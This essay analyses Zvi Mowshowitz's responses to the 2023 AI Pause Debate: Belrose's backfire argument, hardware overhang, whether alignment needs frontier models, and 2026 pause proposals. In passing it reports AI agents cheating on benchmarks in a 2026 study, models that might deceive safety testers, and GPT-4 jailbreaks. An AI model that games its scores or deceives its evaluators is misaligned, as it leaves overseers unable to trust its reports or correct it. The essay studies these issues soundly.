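# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to the backfire and centralization objections in the 2023 AI Pause Debate

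## The 2023 debate and what Mowshowitz wrote about it

The AI Pause Debate was a series of essays published on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023 about whether to push for a halt in the development of more powerful AI systems. The forum is the main discussion site of a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The participants broadly agreed that AI could lead to catastrophe, but disagreed about whether a pause would make that more or less likely. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares that fear and reviews AI news every week, was not one of the invited authors, but he replied to one of the essays while the series was still running.

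### From the open letter to the debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

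Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced the debate on 8 September. He doubted that the letter would bring about a pause, but it had drawn a lot of attention to slowing AI as a strategy. He hoped a debate would clarify the policy options, though he thought a consensus unlikely. He borrowed the format loosely from *Cato Unbound*, an online journal in which invited writers respond to a lead essay. Eleven people agreed to take part, two of them anonymously. Three posts were due on 16 September, then one a day after that.

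The series produced little debate. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had agreed to write the closing summary, complained in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that most people "posted their manifesto and went home". The exception was the comment thread under Nora Belrose's essay against a pause, which has 167 comments, more than any other post in the series, according to the EA Forum's index page, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*.

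### What a pause meant

A pause (or moratorium), in the broad sense that covers most of the proposals, is a halt to training AI models more capable than those that exist, either for a time or until some condition holds. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Advocates usually want a pause to give alignment research time to catch up. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are.

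Alexander found some agreement on how a pause would work. Governments would ban new frontier models, defined, for example, as those trained with more compute (the total calculation used in training) than GPT-4. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. States would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join.

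Alexander sorted the participants into five camps. Nobody in the debate would defend the open letter's simple six-month pause, even though many of them had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the halt might change nothing. Others preferred what Alexander called a surgical pause, which meant waiting until dangerous AI was close and then stopping for as long as the leader's advantage allowed. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right length would be just under two years. A leading lab could do this alone, though it might not know when dangerous AI was close or how large its lead was.

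A regulatory pause would last until governments had an agency able to test new frontier models for signs of danger. People who expected an AI to deceive the testers, or to be too dangerous to test, wanted a total stop. Belrose opposed any pause.

These proposals differ so much that an objection to one can be irrelevant to another. The worry that rivals will catch up applies to a voluntary halt by a few American companies but hardly to a treaty that binds every country. The worry about a world government applies only to the treaty. David Manheim, who wrote for the pause side, said afterwards that his biggest surprise was how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents were arguing against something the supporters had not proposed. Commenters on West's announcement had anticipated this problem. One warned that an undefined "pause" would most likely mean a rule against training runs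 above some compute threshold, and another pointed to a softer version in which the threshold rises every year.

### The essays

Manheim opened with *What's in a Pause?*, which favours a multilateral agreement and an agency to monitor frontier models. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) broadly agreed with him, particularly on the need to pause large training runs. Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about alignment.

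Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would hamper alignment research, drive AI work underground and abroad, and risk a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a halt might last far longer than its supporters wanted. *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, by Quintin Pope of Oregon State University, discussed regulation that leaves AI in the hands of a few large companies.

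In *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, Holly Elmore argues that effective altruists should take their case to the public. They had long worked with companies and regulators, and had much less confidence in protests, advertising and campaigns. As Alexander retells her argument, most people in Western countries already dislike AI and want to stop it, so anyone who wants the same has democratic politics on their side. Elmore was by then leading protests at Meta's office in San Francisco. Her essay has the highest score of any post on the EA Forum index.

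Elmore and Belrose never quite respond to each other directly, but they have a central disagreement. Belrose told readers to judge pause advocacy by the policy that existing governments would probably adopt in response, however good the ideal version might be. A mass campaign can make some kind of pause more likely while giving the campaigners less say over its details. If those details determine whether a pause helps or harms, winning a pause would not prove Elmore right.

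Alexander favoured short, carefully tailored pauses. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But he also thought it more likely than not that without AI, humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a hundred years, most likely because of engineered pandemics, so he did not want a permanent ban. He also doubted that one could last. An online forecasting tool predicted transformative AI in 2040, and even assuming drastic limits on everyone's computing power only moved the date to 2070.

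### Why one reply cannot answer Belrose

In a note at the top of her essay, Belrose gives two independent reasons for opposing a pause. She thinks it unlikely that anyone can ever establish a global pause that achieves what its advocates want. She also thinks such a pause would do net harm, because the global governance needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

A little algebra shows how the halves fit together. Suppose a campaign succeeds in getting some kind of pause, and let *p* be the chance that the pause is global. Call the value of a global pause *G* and the value of a partial one *L*, both measured against having no pause. The expected value of the campaign's success is then

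*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Belrose holds that *p* is small and that *G* and *L* are both negative, so the total is negative whatever *p* is. If a critic convinced her that the fear of tyranny is overblown and *G* is positive, the total could still be negative. With *p* at one in ten (a figure chosen only for illustration), a global pause would have to be more than nine times as good as a partial pause is bad for the total to be positive. If the critic instead showed that partial pauses are harmless, the total would still be negative, because the tyranny argument would still make *G* negative.

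A low chance of a global pause is a reason not to try for one only if the partial pause we would get instead is worse than nothing. Belrose argues that it would be in the last part of her essay. Her point about alignment research applies to both global and partial pauses, since any pause that works keeps stronger models away from researchers. She also places the burden of proof on advocates of a pause, arguing that governments do not pause most new technologies.

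### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz writes the Substack blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He has worked as a professional trader and game designer, according to Clearer Thinking (2023), a podcast he appeared on that December. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning better, many of whom have worried about AI for years.

His weekly AI posts are numbered rather than dated and run to many thousands of words. Each covers dozens of news stories, papers and other people's posts under recurring headings, such as "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" for practical uses and "The Quest for Sane Regulations" for policy. Most items get a link and a few sentences. This format largely explains the form of his reply to Belrose, whose essay was one of the items he covered that week.

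Mowshowitz replied to Belrose's essay in AI #30, published on 21 September 2023, five days after Belrose posted it. The reply appears between notes on Senator Chuck Schumer's meeting with technology executives and the investor Elad Gil's views about regulation. It is four paragraphs long, roughly 300 words, while the forum lists Belrose's essay as a thirteen-minute read.

Mowshowitz first says that Belrose's essay is one-sided. He then sums up her case against realistic pauses (they would be incomplete, or people would get around them, so we shouldn't try) and endorses a comment by Manheim that, as he reads it, shows this to be a straw man. He says Belrose's "true justification" is that she thinks alignment is going well, which he considers a fundamental misunderstanding of the problem. He develops an argument of his own only in the last paragraph, where he disputes the idea that good alignment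 work needs exactly the best models available.

The diagnosis has some merit. In the debate, Belrose persuaded Manheim that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values, with optimists about alignment opposing a pause. But optimism cannot be her whole case, because she wrote that a pause would probably be bad for humanity even if it were good for alignment research.

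Mowshowitz leaves much of Belrose's essay unanswered. Belrose listed ten likely consequences of a pause in Western countries, and Mowshowitz addresses none of them individually. He does not discuss the computing power that could accumulate while training is paused. He also does not discuss tyranny, which is one half of the either-or argument, and he gives the other half two sentences, one of which refers the reader to Manheim.

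Mowshowitz returned to the debate in AI #32, on 5 October, after Alexander had posted his summary on his own blog (the forum's copy is dated 10 October). In a two-sentence entry, Mowshowitz called the event "not-very-debate-like" and added, "I think I've covered all this already."

That is partly true for Belrose. It is hard to reconcile with AI #30 for the others. He does not mention Barnett or Elmore there, although both had already posted, and Pope's essay was published the same day. "All this" may well include his earlier writing, since he had been commenting on the open letter and the reactions to it since the spring. AI #31 came out in the week between, when all the main essays had been published, and is the most likely place for a direct reply to Barnett, Pope or Elmore, if he wrote one at the time.

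| Author | Essay posted | Mowshowitz's response in AI #30 and AI #32 |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim | 16 September | Endorses his comment on Belrose's essay |
| Belrose | 16 September | Four paragraphs in AI #30 |
| Barnett | 19 September | Nothing specific |
| Elmore | 20 September | Nothing by name; related remarks on opinion polls in AI #30 |
| Pope | 21 September | Nothing on this essay; criticism of other work by Pope in AI #32 |

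Mowshowitz's remarks on polls come close to Elmore's position. In AI #30 he discusses surveys by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, including a question on legal liability that split 73 to 11. He concludes that politicians who act against extinction risk should expect to become more popular, but cautions that the pollsters probably did not word their questions neutrally.

Pope had just won a prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and Mowshowitz wrote a separate response to the winning essay as well as several paragraphs in AI #32. Both are about what human evolution can teach us about AI, and neither mentions Pope's warning about centralized power, though the amount of material makes this easy to miss.

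AI #32 also has a short item on a different kind of pause, in which the labs would agree to stop if anyone's model failed a safety evaluation and to resume once they had met new safety thresholds. The proposal raised concerns about antitrust law. Mowshowitz thought it crazy that this was still a concern, and was confident that the government would approve such an agreement if the companies asked. So he was willing to discuss workable designs for a pause, but he did not connect this one to Belrose's doubts about how real pauses would go.

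### The charge of "soldier mindset"

Mowshowitz opened his reply by agreeing with several commenters that Belrose's post "feels very soldier mindset", using every available argument with no attempt at balance. This is a serious criticism among rationalists. The term "soldier mindset" comes from the writer Julia Galef, who contrasts soldiers, who reason to defend a position, with scouts, who reason to find out what is true.

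It also seems a little unfair. West had announced that Belrose would outline some of the risks of a pause, so a one-sided post was more or less to be expected. Belrose also conceded that some good alignment work would get done during a pause, and that parts of her forecast were probably wrong.

Even if the charge of one-sidedness is fair, it doesn't refute any of Belrose's arguments. Whether chips keep getting cheaper during a pause, or whether a treaty needs an oppressive government behind it, doesn't depend on her frame of mind when she wrote. One-sidedness does affect how much a reader should infer from the number of arguments. Ten bad consequences count for less if the author looked only for bad ones, and a sensible reader will ask which good ones are missing.

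## Would a pause slow alignment research?

Belrose's first objection to a pause is that it would stop alignment researchers from learning by experiment. People almost never get a complex system right on the first try. Engineers fix bugs in software and design flaws in cars by watching how the system behaves, correcting it and watching again. Belrose thinks alignment depends on the same feedback.

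A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thinks they have little left to learn from those models because, in her view, GPT-4 is already about as aligned as it could be. Users in 2023 could "jailbreak" GPT-4, meaning trick it into producing harmful text, but she counts that as a lack of robustness, not of alignment, since a con artist can also fool a well-meaning human assistant. She also thinks alignment research is almost inseparable from work on capabilities. One of her examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kind of answers people rate highly. If such advances also make models more capable, halting capabilities research might halt much alignment research too.

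Belrose bases her prediction about a pause on the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thinks this work taught us very little and spread some misleading ideas, and she expects a pause to bring another such "winter". When a commenter pointed out how many experiments people could still run on existing models, Belrose softened the claim. She called the earlier period a "cautionary tale" and said she expected research of "considerably lower quality", not a literal return to pure theory.

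Another commenter gave a better reason to doubt the analogy. The early researchers were partly guessing because they didn't know what kind of system advanced AI would be. By 2023 most people in the field expected it to come from deep learning (the training of large neural networks), and a pause wouldn't change that expectation.

Slower research also doesn't have to mean less research in total. Suppose alignment research normally advances by *a* units a year, but only by *b* units a year during a pause, and that dangerous AI is *T* years away. Without a pause, researchers will have made *aT* units of progress when it arrives. If a pause of *D* years simply pushes everything back, they will have made

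*aT* + *bD*

Even if alignment research moves at a tenth of its normal speed during a pause, researchers end up knowing more than they would have without one, provided they still get as many years of normal research. One commenter made roughly this point, that a pause would delay capabilities and alignment together. So Belrose needs to show either that alignment research would go backward during a pause, because false theories take hold when nobody can test them, or that a pause would leave fewer years of normal research. She suggests both, but the loss of years would come mostly from computing power building up during the pause, which is a separate argument.

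### Belrose's optimism about alignment

Belrose spends much of the essay arguing that alignment is going well and will probably continue to. She compares AI with children and pets. Parents can't see most of what happens in a child's brain, let alone edit it, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most people still turn out fairly decent. By contrast, Belrose calls a neural network a white box, because researchers can read and change every number in it. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to change each number slightly to improve the model's score, gradient descent makes the changes, and the process repeats many times. Belrose thinks a model could hardly hide anything from this process. A secret plan to kill people wouldn't earn better ratings, so training would almost surely make it less likely.

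Several commenters found "white box" misleading because being able to read billions of unlabelled numbers isn't the same as understanding them. One compared a trained network to a terabyte of compiled code. Belrose answered that gradient descent works on networks but not on compiled code, and that it is enough for "good-enough alignment". Although she was head of interpretability at EleutherAI, where she studied what goes on inside networks, she called that work "icing on the cake". Pope has similarly defended the phrase, arguing that white-box training gives better control even when the person using it has no idea how the system works inside.

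If nobody needs to understand the network, a lot depends on whether it still behaves well in situations that training didn't cover. Belrose accepted this. She called getting an AI to internalize a goal "a generalization problem", and thought the evidence from language models was encouraging.

One commenter didn't see how this was relevant to a pause. Belrose replied that if alignment is likely to go well anyway, a pause has less to gain, so its side effects should weigh more. Belrose put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1–2%. But as the commenter pointed out, if alignment is easy, damage to alignment research also matters less, because the work can go more slowly.

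Belrose ranked the effects of an enforced global pause, putting tyranny first, a sudden jump in capability second, and "maybe we get net positive alignment research" third. So by her own account a global pause might help alignment research, and her case against one rests mainly on other objections.

### Necessary or sufficient?

In AI #30, Mowshowitz wrote that he was "deeply, deeply skeptical" that good alignment work needs exactly the best models available. He argued that if today's best model is necessary for good work, it is unlikely to be sufficient, because researchers will eventually have to align far more capable systems. If it is sufficient, it is unlikely to be necessary, because a slightly weaker model would probably do. And if it is both now, he asked why it would still be both in a few months.

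This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that useful research starts at some level of capability and that today's frontier is that level. Belrose came close to that view when she wrote that alignment research might be unable to flourish while capabilities research was on hold.

But Belrose doesn't need so strong a claim. If researchers learn something new from each generation of models, then today's best model is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient, and Mowshowitz's dilemma doesn't apply. Researchers would still lose something if they couldn't have the next model. Belrose could even agree that today's best model is insufficient, since she expects researchers to use well-tested models from one generation to help align the next. How much they would lose in a pause is then a question of degree, and neither writer tried to estimate it.

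A reader of AI #30 wrote that if Mowshowitz believed people could make progress without cutting-edge models, he should be tracking and encouraging that progress in his weekly posts.

Two weeks later, in AI #32, Mowshowitz returned to the question. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had commented on recent interpretability work that used Llama 2, a Meta model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Mowshowitz agreed that Llama 2 had sped up public interpretability research, but asked how much of that research had required it, when researchers could have used a weaker model or sought a lab's cooperation. He also repeated his point from AI #30 that there would be a stronger model the next year, and the results would have to apply to that one too.

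So Mowshowitz conceded that a better model can help at the margin, which is enough for Belrose's argument in principle. But Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so a ban on training anything beyond GPT-4 would have left it available. The researchers benefited from being able to look inside a model, which depends much more on who publishes or shares the parameters than on how capable the most advanced models are.

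### Do lessons from current models carry over?

Mowshowitz's charge that Belrose misunderstands the alignment problem is about future models. He objects that she takes success with current models as a sign of being ahead on much more capable ones, and that she treats ideas that aren't relevant to current models as failures. He states this in AI #30 without much argument. Around the time of AI #32, he argued for it in his response to Pope's prize-winning essay.

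Pope's essay is about the "sharp left turn", a hypothesis that an AI's abilities will at some point broaden very quickly while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who believe this often cite human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, but then human abilities grew quickly, and people now pursue many other things.

Pope thinks culture explains humans' take-off in capabilities. Most of what other animals learn dies with them, but humans began to pass on what they learned, which made learning enormously more efficient. AI developers already preserve what one generation of models has learned, so he doesn't expect a similar leap in AI. He does expect smaller jumps, for example when AIs start contributing to AI research. He thinks alignment methods will mostly keep working through these jumps, and that researchers can study the risks by experimenting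 on current systems.

Mowshowitz replied that AIs doing AI research would be much like humans developing culture. He argued that many copies of a human-level researcher, working at machine speed, could accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. He thought Pope was assuming the conclusion about experiments on current systems, because the dispute was about whether results from those systems would still apply to dangerous ones. He allowed that the success of current methods was "not zero evidence".

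He argued that evolution should be treated the same way. If civilization had developed gradually and humans had remained devoted to spreading their genes, people would have found that reassuring, so the opposite observation must be some evidence for concern. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how strong the evidence is. Pope thinks evolution and machine learning differ in too many specific ways for the analogy to be useful.

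Mowshowitz's view weakens the usual argument for a pause, which is that existing research would have time to catch up. If experiments on current models teach us little about far more capable ones, several more years of them would also teach us little. He could answer that a pause leaves time for theory or better government, or just that it delays the danger, and those may be good reasons to support one.

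In January 2024 Mowshowitz covered an exchange between Belrose and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Belrose had compared the chance of an alien mind arising in a neural network to the chance of a Boltzmann brain forming, a brain assembled by accident from randomly moving particles. Yudkowsky answered that you can train a network to predict what nice people will say without making it nice inside.

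Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky and thought Belrose was far too confident, because her theory might be wrong. In his view, bigger models get better at the behavior that training rewards, which is acting in ways that people rate highly. That behavior may differ from what people want once the situation changes.

One reader objected that GPT-4 already did what people wanted in unfamiliar situations. Another thought both sides were overconfident, since nobody knew how these networks generalize, and actually becoming nice might be a fairly natural way to learn to predict nice behaviour. That seems a reasonable view for early 2024. Mowshowitz had given up on the participants settling the disagreement in writing and hoped they would record a conversation.

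### Experiments from 2026

Several works from 2026 bear on whether useful alignment research needs frontier models, though none is about the 2023 debate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief). The misbehaving models were small open-weight ones with roughly two to seven billion parameters, while the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model from Anthropic.

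Five agents worked on each problem in parallel, for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, get a score and try again. The rules barred it from using a stronger model's answers as training data, so the gains couldn't come from a frontier model passing on its own good behaviour. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the new method had closed:

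(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.85 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it did not improve every benchmark. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

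The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents averaged 85% on deception, while the proposals of six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair comparison. The humans had up to eight hours to come up with an idea and no chance to revise it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat.

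The study by Chen and colleagues is encouraging for Mowshowitz because it shows that researchers can find methods that reduce measurable failures by studying models far behind the frontier. But it also helps Belrose, because Opus 4.8 found the methods. If governments had frozen AI at the level of GPT-4 in 2023, there would be no Opus 4.8 to run 150 experiments on a problem in two days. Belrose can now argue that a pause would deprive alignment research of models that do the research, which is a better argument than her original one about the models that researchers study.

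That argument gets weaker the later a pause begins. If one began at the end of 2026, these agents would already exist, and a ban on training stronger models wouldn't stop them from experimenting on the current ones. The agents don't have to be the best available either. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. In an earlier study, Anthropic had nine Claude agents work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. For about $18,000, they recovered 97% of the performance that the strong model loses by not having correct answers to learn from.

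All these problems came with a score, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks don't, and that automated research on them could look convincing while containing errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs even when the scores and rules were clear.Demonstrating that a method still works on a model 4.7 times larger also covers only the step from a small model to a somewhat bigger one, which is much smaller than the leap that worries Mowshowitz.

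Chen and colleagues used Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations, to check whether the improvements carried over to new situations. Although they hadn't used Petri scores to choose the methods, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every problem. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't generalize. So researchers can learn something about which methods generalize without using the newest model.

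Anthropic cautions that Petri is only a proxy for misalignment in real use, and that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The results therefore don't settle Mowshowitz's doubts about reading too much into success with current models. These gaps also give Belrose a reason to want researchers to have each new model, since researchers can't check whether a method still works on a model that nobody has trained.

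## Would a partial or temporary pause make things worse?

Belrose also predicts what people outside a pause would do and what would happen when it ends. She assumes a pause won't be global, because a country that refused to sign a treaty, or signed and cheated, could gain an enormous economic and military advantage. She isn't reassured by the ban on chemical weapons, because she expects AI weapons to be far more useful. She therefore considers a pause in one or more Western countries, and expects AI elsewhere to keep improving "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace".

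She expects some labs to carry on illegally under such a pause, renting computing power abroad to avoid detection. The researchers who care least about safety would go to work for foreign labs, often without leaving home, and foreign governments would promote AI research to get ahead while they could. Legal labs would look for loopholes, such as building a model that has fewer parameters than GPT-4 but uses them more efficiently. Enforcement would get harder every year as chips became cheaper and smaller.

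She also expects trouble between governments. Countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that hadn't, and she quotes Yudkowsky's remark that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Governments would quarrel over when to lift the pause, and political pressure to lift it quickly would build as rivals caught up.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Belrose doesn't say how large the effects would be, and for foreign rivals the size matters a lot. If rivals move at a fraction *f* of their normal speed during a pause of *m* months, the pausing countries lose *fm* months of their lead. Belrose's "somewhat reduced pace" already implies that *f* is less than one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support this in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), where they argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones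 too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If *f* were a half, a year's pause would still shorten the lead by six months, which could be more than the whole lead.

### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that accumulates unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Belrose points out that most proposals, including the open letter's, would stop the training of new models but let chip makers keep improving their products. Graphics chips do most AI training, and from 2006 to 2021 the computing power they provided per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

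Belrose considers a sudden jump very dangerous because people would have less time to notice and correct what a new model was doing wrong. She thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from such jumps. Existing models would get somewhat stronger even during the pause, since cheaper chips would let a model generate many ideas and check its own work.

The size of the jump depends on spending as well as chips. Suppose, for illustration, that without a pause companies double their spending on the largest training run every year, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. In four years, spending grows 16-fold and computing power per dollar grows 4-fold, so the largest run uses 64 times as much computing power. Now suppose governments forbid any run larger than the current largest for four years, then lift the ban all at once.

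| What companies have when the ban ends | Growth in spending | Growth in power per dollar | Jump in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips they kept buying at the old pace | 16-fold | 4-fold | Up to 64-fold |
| The old budget, spent on new chips | None | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Only the chips they had at the start | None | None | None |

The 64-fold jump would happen only if companies kept buying chips for four years while unable to train bigger models on them. They would have some reason to, because they could still run existing models for customers during a pause on training. The supporter of a pause makes this point in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

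But investors are also paying for the prospect of better models. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably end the investment boom and leave only Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, to drive AI forward. wolajacy opposes a pause for this reason, fearing that nobody would ever build superintelligence. But if a pause did end the boom, the overhang would be much smaller, because companies wouldn't have 16 times as much to spend.

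The paused world never ends up with more computing power in these cases than it would have had anyway. Without the pause, the largest training run grows about 2.8-fold a year and reaches 64 times its original size in year four. If AI becomes dangerous at 8 times the original size, the world without a pause gets there in year two, and the paused world gets there no earlier than year four. But the pause skips the models in between, which researchers could have studied before anyone built the largest one. So the question is whether a later, steeper rise is worse than an earlier, steadier one.

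Governments could lift the ban in stages. Belrose answers that the amount of hardware companies could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. She is right, at least if the limit ever catches up. If the limit rose eightfold a year after the four-year ban, it would take another four years to reach the level it would have had without a pause. During those years, researchers would face an eightfold increase each year instead of a 2.8-fold one, though that is much less frightening than a single 64-fold increase. But Belrose doubts that governments would stick to a careful schedule.

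Researchers also keep finding better algorithms that get more out of the same chips, and a ban on large runs wouldn't stop them from experimenting with small ones. Suppose these improvements normally double every year what a given amount of computing can do, but only every two years during the pause. After four years, they have multiplied it by 4 instead of 16. Combined with the full 64-fold hardware jump, that is a 256-fold increase, compared with 1,024-fold without a pause.

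If algorithmic progress didn't slow down at all, the paused world could catch up completely. The ban would also weaken even while in force, because after four years the largest legal training run would be equivalent to 16 of the original ones. To hold capability steady, a government would have to keep lowering the limit.

### Was it a straw man?

In AI #30, Mowshowitz passed over the overhang and relied on Manheim's comment that Belrose was attacking a straw man.

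In that comment, under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Manheim quoted statements as evidence that people in the debate weren't asking for the pause Belrose attacked. In one, from his own essay, he called a halt by a single company or country "not credible without assurances" and likely to favour the least responsible developers. According to another, a pause is useful only if people use it to set up governance that reduces risk afterwards. According to a third, progress may partly catch up after a slowdown, so that powerful AI comes later but "crunch time is shortened", which is close to Belrose's own worry about overhang.

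Manheim later added that Bensinger might be an exception. Bensinger called a voluntary and temporary moratorium "an obviously good idea", though he thought it wouldn't be nearly enough on its own. He also thought "not credible" was too strong. The open letter that started the argument had asked for a six-month pause.

Belrose is forecasting what governments would do, so her argument doesn't require anyone to want the pause she describes. Predicting the likely form of a policy isn't a straw man, even if its supporters would be horrified by the result.

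Mowshowitz's summary also leaves out her premise that an incomplete pause would be worse than nothing. To answer her, he needed to argue that advocates could get a better-designed pause, or that even an incomplete one would do more good than harm, but he argues neither in AI #30.

So Belrose makes the stronger case in the exchange about straw men, but her forecast may still be wrong. She assumes that governments will leave hardware out of the pause, fail to include rival countries and then lift the pause abruptly. Each of these is quite likely, but all three together are less likely, and a pause that avoided even one might do much less damage. For example, a two-year pause that ended in stages would leave only a small overhang even if governments did nothing about chips.

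### Stopping alone

By 2026 Alexander thought that many people worried about AI did want companies and countries to stop on their own. He named this position "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). As he defines it, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its competitors won't, and its concerned employees should quit, whatever their role. A country that shares the concern should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

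Alexander still wants a global pause, preferably for decades, which he calls Plan A. His Plan C is for a world where a global pause is unachievable. The leading safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their lead over everyone else lasted, using the time to align AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. They would release the result just before their rivals caught up. This is much like the "surgical pause" he described in 2023. A company that stops now would lose the lead it needs for this plan, and Alexander thinks stopping would do little or nothing to make a global pause more likely. His argument is now similar to Belrose's case against a partial pause.

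The trade-off is easy to write down. Let *q* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance that humanity survives if it gets one, and *c* the chance that it survives if it doesn't. Suppose that stopping alone raises *q* by Δ but lowers *c* by δ. Then stopping improves the overall odds only if

Δ(*a* − *c* + δ) > (1 − *q*)δ

With invented values of 10% for *q*, 80% for *a*, 40% for *c* and 10 percentage points for δ, stopping has to raise the chance of a global pause by more than 18 points, which is a large effect for one company to have. If stopping does no harm to Plan C (δ = 0), any increase is enough.

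Mowshowitz (2026) disputed this cost two days later in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He agrees that a global pause is the best outcome and that it probably won't happen. He calls this Alexander's strongest point, because it means that many of the futures in which things go well depend on Plan C. He also concedes that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could hurt Plan C. He expects reasonable forms to help it on balance, though he says it is unclear whether the net effect is positive or negative. He thinks that leaving the major labs and raising the alarm obviously achieves something, and that advancing capabilities obviously uses up time. He also thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

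This answer to the backfire objection is better than the one in AI #30 because Mowshowitz now accepts that some partial pauses could do harm, and argues about which ones. He also thinks that he and Alexander differ less in practice than they appear to.

Others objected to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that it amounts to the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race, which says that we are the good guys and so we should go faster. He worries about what happens when everyone who is sure they are right acts this way.

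Alexander answered that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He also accepts that those companies might fail to arrange a pause among themselves (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). That is a serious weakness in Plan C, because a company's lead doesn't improve safety unless the company eventually stops to use it.

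### Pauses with conditions

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) revived the charge of straw-manning, this time against Alexander. He proposes that a leading lab stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, but resume if the others don't follow. Its staff would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

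This design addresses several of Belrose's predictions. The lab's researchers have less reason to leave for a careless rival, and a short pause leaves little time for an overhang to build up. The main drawback is that the lab could lose some or all of its lead. A company six months ahead that waited two months for others to join would lose as much as a third of its lead, and a company two months ahead could lose all of it.

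Irving thinks a company's promise to stop if its rivals do is harder to carry out than it looks, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies tend not to do. His own plan partly shares this problem, since the company must still decide when it has waited long enough. But by then it has already stopped, and its rivals can see that it was serious.

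The AI Futures Project wants the United States to try something similar. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

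A pause can also depend on a safety test. Mowshowitz discussed one such scheme in AI #32, where the obstacle was antitrust law. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, sees deeper problems with a related idea, which would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if it can't.

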